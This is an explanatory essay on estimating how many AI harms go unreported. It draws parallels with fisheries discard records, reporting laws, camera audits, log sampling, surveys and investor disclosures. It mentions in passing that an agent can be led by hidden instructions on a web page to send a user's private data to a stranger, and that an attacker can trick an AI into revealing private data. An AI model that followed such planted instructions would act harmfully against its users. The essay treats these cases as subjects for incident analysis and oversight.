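The fraction is hard to choose. In the studies of severe skin reactions to medicines, doctors reported anywhere from 4% to over 70% of cases. Those fractions would set the chatbot's trigger anywhere from 4 reports to more than 70. A single default would also be unfair to careful companies. Alder and Birch, the two invented chatbots with 50 recorded incidents each, would both get an estimate of 500 harms, even though Alder caused 100 and Birch 1,000.

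The regulator could let companies earn a lower multiplier. If an independent check showed that half of Alder's harms reached the record, the regulator would multiply its count by two instead of ten. This would give companies a reason to measure what they miss. Without such a check, the default of ten is as arbitrary as the 450 tonnes, but it is probably closer to the truth than assuming there are no unreported harms.

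### Making anglers report

The European Union has made reporting compulsory for some recreational catches. According to European Boating Industry's *EU launches RecFishing app as part of new EU Fisheries Control Regulation*, 22 coastal countries must collect the data, and the European Commission launched a shared phone app for this on 9 January 2026. Countries are introducing the app as they become ready.

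The duty covers only some species. According to DGRM's *Sistema Eletrónico de Registo de Capturas*, a page from the Portuguese fisheries authority, anglers must register and report their daily catch of species for which the EU restricts recreational fishing, for example with a bag limit. In Portugal these include sea bass and bluefin tuna. An angler who throws back ten fish of an unrestricted species doesn't have to report them.

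According to BoatNews' *Recreational sea fishing*, French anglers must declare released fish on the same day if the species is on the list, even if they never keep anything. The Dutch government's *Saltwater anglers must record catches via app* says anglers there will probably have to record whether they kept or released each fish. Recording releases improves on a count of landed fish, but it supplies only the number released, so scientists would still need a release mortality rate to estimate how many died.

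A legal duty to report also doesn't produce data straight away. The Connexion's *Fishing in France* reported that the French rule had formally taken effect in January 2026, but the government had suspended it while waiting for technical changes to the app. LegaSea argues that compulsory reporting would be very hard to enforce in New Zealand, and the same must be true in Europe. If only the keenest anglers use the app, the figures will have the same self-selection problem as a voluntary diary.

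### What the AI reporting laws cover

AI reporting laws have much the same gaps. Mengesha and colleagues reviewed the main ones as of May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that supply or use "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office |
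| California's SB 53 | A handful of leading AI developers | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over an AI system | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of leading AI developers | Much the same as in California | State authorities |

None of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports. In Europe, the reports go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine them. Even if every company complied, the public wouldn't learn how many serious incidents had occurred, and perhaps no official would know either.

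Article 73 will probably produce few reports for some time. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement doesn't affect general-purpose models, which come under Article 55.

The definitions exclude most of the harms that incident databases already miss. If the pharmacy chatbot wrongly told a customer she could combine two medicines and she fell ill, the American laws wouldn't apply, because one illness is far from a catastrophe. In Europe, the pharmacy would have to report it only if the chatbot counted as high-risk and the illness as a serious incident. Mengesha and colleagues think the legal definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. The pharmacy would also have to find out about the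 illness, just as a lender can't report that its credit-scoring model marks down certain postcodes until it notices.

Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts China. Rules from 2023 require generative AI providers there to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about illegal content. Whether that is incident reporting depends on the definition. The duty to tell the government presumably doesn't cover medical advice that is false but legal.

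H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2026, would define kinds of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) supports starting on a voluntary basis and expects the definitions and thresholds to be politically difficult.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, such as an attacker tricking an AI system into revealing private data. Governments have collected information about software flaws for decades, and companies generally see this as in their interest. Records of people harmed by a product are more contentious because victims can use them in court. The advice is sensible for what governments can achieve soon, but bad medical advice, compulsive chatbot use and biased credit scores aren't security incidents. A government that stopped there would improve the record of harms that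 companies already have reason to track.

Learning from incidents also conflicts with punishing people for them. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems in other industries rarely do both well, because people who expect a fine are less likely to come forward. They suggest separate systems, one for companies to report their own failures and another for members of the public to make complaints that lead to audits. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, such as pilots, flight attendants and air traffic controllers.

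Accepting reports through several channels would also help with counting, because a pharmacist, a patient and an AI company may each know about different cases, or different parts of the same case. But it would produce more duplicates, which somebody has to match and remove.

### Banning discards

Another approach is to stop people from discarding fish, so that the landed count includes fish they would have thrown back. The EU's landing obligation requires commercial crews to bring ashore most fish of species under catch limits. New Zealand requires crews to land all their catch unless an exception applies, according to Scoop's *Rollout Of Onboard Cameras To Continue*.

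If crews obey a discard ban, the count becomes much more complete. But small or damaged fish take up space in the hold, earn little, and may use up quota that the crew would rather keep for valuable fish. An unobserved crew can save money by throwing them overboard and leaving them out of the logbook. A badly enforced ban can therefore make the record worse, because the crew might have recorded those fish as legal discards before the ban.

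New Zealand officials wrote in *Regulatory Impact Statement Amendments to the Fisheries Act 1996* that the country's landing and discard rules "may not be working as efficiently" as they could. In 2024, the fisheries minister, Shane Jones, proposed letting crews return more fish to the sea if cameras or observers verified the catch. The discards would still count against each fisher's catch limit. The proposal would lift the ban on discarding these fish in exchange for a better record of the catch.

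A ban would hardly work for anglers. Maggs and colleagues call it impractical because people would break it at sea, where enforcement is very difficult. Abolishing the minimum size wouldn't end releases either, since many anglers prefer to keep large fish. A more limited rule would let anglers keep undersized snapper that have swallowed the hook. More than 80% of those fish die anyway, so keeping them would move many unrecorded deaths into the landed count with little harm to the stock. But the rule could tempt anglers to claim falsely that a small fish had swallowed the hook.

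### A duty to record every known failure

The AI version of a landing obligation would be a duty to record every failure a company knows about. If regulators or the press judged companies by the number of failures recorded, companies would have a reason to look for fewer. Suppose that two chatbots each give 1,000 dangerous answers in a year. One company reviews 10% of its conversations and finds 100 of the dangerous answers, while the other reviews 1% and finds 10. The first company would appear ten times worse because it reviewed more conversations.

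Lawsuits strengthen this incentive. McGregor explains that a company's written record of harm can be used as evidence against it. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar cases were waiting. The companies that best understand AI failures therefore have good reason not to write them down. Many collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which contain similar information without describing it as harm.

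McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's legal liability. This could well make products safer. A rule that a chatbot must check for dangerous combinations of medicines protects later customers even if the file doesn't mention the person whose harm prompted it. But the proposal doesn't add to the public count, so it is less useful for finding out how common such failures are, and people who were harmed might have a harder time proving it.

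A better duty would require companies to look for failures as well as record them. The regulator could require every large provider to review a fixed-size random sample of its conversations, and penalise it for hiding failures but not for finding them. The two companies above would then find about the same number. The duty would also have to be selective, because a log that included every misspelled name would make the dangerous failures hard to find. A company could begin with failures that, like swallowed hooks in snapper, are much more likely than others to end badly, such as wrong doses or replies that encourage suicide.

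### What cameras did to the logbooks

The best evidence that outside observation improves a record comes from New Zealand's inshore fishing boats. *Overview of the rollout of on-board cameras on commercial fishing vessels* (Bolger, 2024) is a briefing to the fisheries minister on the first six months of a programme to put cameras on about 255 of the country's roughly 800 commercial vessels. Those 255 boats take about 85% of the inshore finfish catch.

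Each boat has two to four cameras, which film the crew as they haul in, sort and return fish. The system uploads the footage and matches it to the crew's electronic logbook. Officials then choose some fishing events, such as a single tow of a trawl net, and record what they see in the footage. They compare their notes with the logbook to look for large differences.

Reported catches changed quickly. These figures compare the same boats before and after they got cameras, with the earlier period starting in 2018:

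| What crews reported | Change by February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Volume of discarded fish | Up 30% |
| Number of species among the discards | Up 70% |
| Undersized snapper discarded by trawlers | 12.8 times as much |
| Kingfish discarded by trawlers | 9.5 times as much |
| Encounters with albatrosses | 3.7 times as many |
| Dolphin captures | 2.5 times as many |

These changes give a rough reporting fraction, the share of discards that the old logbooks recorded. If crews discarded the same amount in both periods and the new reports are complete, the old logbooks recorded 1 ÷ 1.3, or about 77%, of discards by volume. For undersized snapper from trawlers, they recorded only 1 ÷ 12.8, or about 8%. If crews still leave some discards out, the old fractions were lower.

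But crews may not have discarded the same amount. Bolger had no comparison group of similar boats without cameras, and the period with cameras lasted only a few months. Small snapper may have become more common, or the crews may have fished at different times of year. But crews on film may also avoid unwanted fish, which would hide part of the earlier under-reporting. A sudden rise when the cameras arrived is most likely due mainly to better reporting, but the exact fractions aren't reliable.

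The figures also changed quickly. RNZ (2024) reported that by 1 April the increase in discards had reached 46%, and that dolphin captures were seven times as high as before, up from 2.5 times. Dolphin captures are rare, so a few more can change the multiple a lot. Seafood New Zealand's *The value add of cameras* fairly criticizes such comparisons, because an increase of 950% can mean one extra fish per fishing event. The 30% increase in total discards is a better guide to how much fish was missing than the 12.8-fold increase for one species.

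Officials got this result by reviewing only part of the footage, about 2,100 of the almost 6,500 fishing events they had received on film. They referred 41 of the reviewed events, or 1.9%, to investigators. A later figure from Seafood New Zealand puts the reviewed share at around 27%. Crews don't know in advance which events officials will check, so they have a reason to record all of them properly.

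Cameras are expensive to run. Bolger forecast a cost of NZ$15.3 million a year, or about NZ$60,000 per boat. Other countries are adopting them anyway. Heath (2026), in *England to require cameras on large fishing vessels to protect marine life*, reported in November that large vessels in England will be legally required to have cameras.

### Reviewing a sample of AI logs

AI companies that keep their logs already have something like the footage. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that developers and the organisations that use their agents keep records of what each agent did and give them to investigators on request. The records would include the user's instructions, the agent's written reasoning and its use of tools such as a web browser. Public incident databases usually lack this information because it is sensitive.

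Ezell and colleagues mainly want to find the causes of incidents that people already know about. If an agent sends someone's private data to a stranger, reviewers might find in the log that the agent had read a web page containing hidden instructions. To count incidents that nobody knows about, reviewers would also need to look at logs from ordinary use.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations about medicines in a year, and the provider's own records list 2,000 dangerous replies. An outside reviewer reads 2,000 conversations chosen at random and finds dangerous replies in 20 of them, or 1%. That implies a total of about 10,000, of which the provider has recorded about a fifth. Because the reviewer found only 20, the true total could be anywhere from about 6,000 to 15,000, and the provider could have recorded anywhere from about 13% to 33% of it. Even this wide range is far narrower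 than any available for AI harm today.

Random sampling works badly for rare failures. If only one conversation in 100,000 contained a dangerous reply, a sample of 2,000 would almost certainly include none. Reviewers could search for risky topics instead, but they would need to know how likely each conversation was to be selected to estimate a total from their findings. New Zealand's reviewers have the same difficulty. According to Seafood New Zealand, they combine random checks with a focus on high-risk areas and trips that involved protected species.

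An independent review also depends on who controls the record. Fisheries New Zealand owns the cameras, and a skipper can't decide which footage to upload, but an AI provider stores its own logs and could delete or filter them before a reviewer arrived. The reviewer would therefore have to choose the sample, and the law would have to set a minimum period for keeping logs.

Mengesha and colleagues report that European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor their products after release, and that developers of systemic-risk models are expected to do the same under a code of practice. Neither the law nor the code specifies how to analyse the data, so two companies could follow the rules and still produce figures that can't be compared.

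Privacy is the strongest objection to outside review. Many fishers live on their boats for months at a time, and Bolger notes that even footage of lawful fishing could be used to damage their reputations. Critics quoted in Greenpeace's *Jones fails to force through Fisheries Amendment Bill before election* (2026) said a bill to change New Zealand's fisheries law would have blocked public access to the footage. In June 2026, a parliamentary committee heard that the bill wouldn't pass before that year's election.

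Conversations with chatbots are much more private than what happens on the deck of a trawler, but a useful count doesn't require publishing them. Reviewers could work under strict confidentiality, with names removed, and publish only how many conversations they read, how they chose them and how many contained dangerous replies.

### Surveying the public

A log rarely shows what a user did after closing the chat, so for many common harms the only way to find out is to ask people. Anderson used surveys to ask American consumers about fraud. Researchers could similarly ask a random sample of people whether they had followed a chatbot's advice and come to harm.

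Surveys would suit harms that build slowly in private, such as compulsive chatbot use. Researchers could ask teenagers how much they use chatbots and whether it interferes with sleep or school, without waiting for a tragedy or a newspaper article.

Surveys are much less useful for rare harms. Suppose researchers question 10,000 people in a country with 250 million adults, so that each answer represents 25,000 people. If one adult in 100 has suffered a harm, about 100 respondents should report it, and the estimate will be accurate to within about 20%. If the harm affects one adult in 100,000, there are 2,500 victims in the country and probably none in the sample. One person who ticks the wrong box would then add 25,000 victims to the estimate.

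The survey's wording would need as much care as in the American fishing surveys, where anglers reported trips from outside the period in question. Someone who had a bad experience with a chatbot two years ago might likewise mention it in a survey about the past year. Asking people first whether they have ever had such an experience, and then when, might reduce the error.

Even a well-designed survey can't identify people who don't know that AI harmed them, such as borrowers whom a model scored lower because of their postcode. Researchers need the lender's records to find those cases.

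Surveys can also supply one part of a calculation. Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating how many people are exposed to voice-cloning scams by combining census data on age with survey data on how often people encounter them. Where there are no figures to combine, they would ask experts for a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, they recommend giving no estimate. This rule is sensible because the midpoint of such a wide range would look much more certain than it is.

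### Rates published by AI companies

AI companies can provide the number of conversations or users, which news reports and surveys cannot. For example, OpenAI's usage figures made it possible to estimate how many conversations about suicide Americans have with chatbots, though not how many people came to harm.

Published rates and surveys could together do for AI what the release mortality rate does for fish:

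harms = bad replies × share that users act on × share of those that cause harm

Suppose a provider reviews a sample of its replies and estimates that it gave a million bad ones about medicines in a year. A follow-up survey finds that users act on 5% of them, and a medical study finds that 10% of those users fall ill. That gives 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5,000 illnesses. All three input numbers are invented, and the 10% would be the hardest to measure because some of those users would have fallen ill anyway.

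Companies would have to publish more than a percentage for this to work. If a provider changes its definition of a bad reply, or starts using better software to detect them, the rate can rise or fall even if nothing has changed for users. With each figure, companies would need to publish a definition that stays the same, the number of conversations they reviewed and how they chose them. An outside check on a small sample would show whether a company's judgements were reasonable.

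### What companies tell investors

Companies listed in the United States already must disclose risks that matter to investors and can face legal action for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* tests whether these disclosures cover AI harm. The researchers took 1,901 recorded incidents in which a company involved had filed reports with the securities regulator both before and after the incident. They checked whether the filings mentioned the type of risk that the incident involved, such as discrimination or false information.

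In half of the cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident. Coverage depended heavily on who bore the consequences. Filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. A car crash can lead to a recall or a lawsuit, but a voter misled by a fake video seldom has a claim against anyone.

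The companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. This isn't evidence that they broke the law, because a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a firm the size of Alphabet. Amazon had previously disclosed the relevant risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, while Tesla had done so for 93%, probably because driver-assistance crashes are a more obvious threat to its business.

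Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though it barely changed for harms to society. The study also leaves out 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents the researchers collected, because they involved no company registered with the regulator. OpenAI, which the researchers classed as a private company, is one of the largest omissions.

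A company can also mention a risk without counting the harm. When companies disclosed a risk both before and after an incident, they left the wording unchanged in 45% of cases and made only general edits in another 44%. The researchers cite earlier evidence that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Those operators had to disclose what had gone wrong, whereas an AI company can warn every year that its chatbot might give false information without disclosing how many people were harmed.
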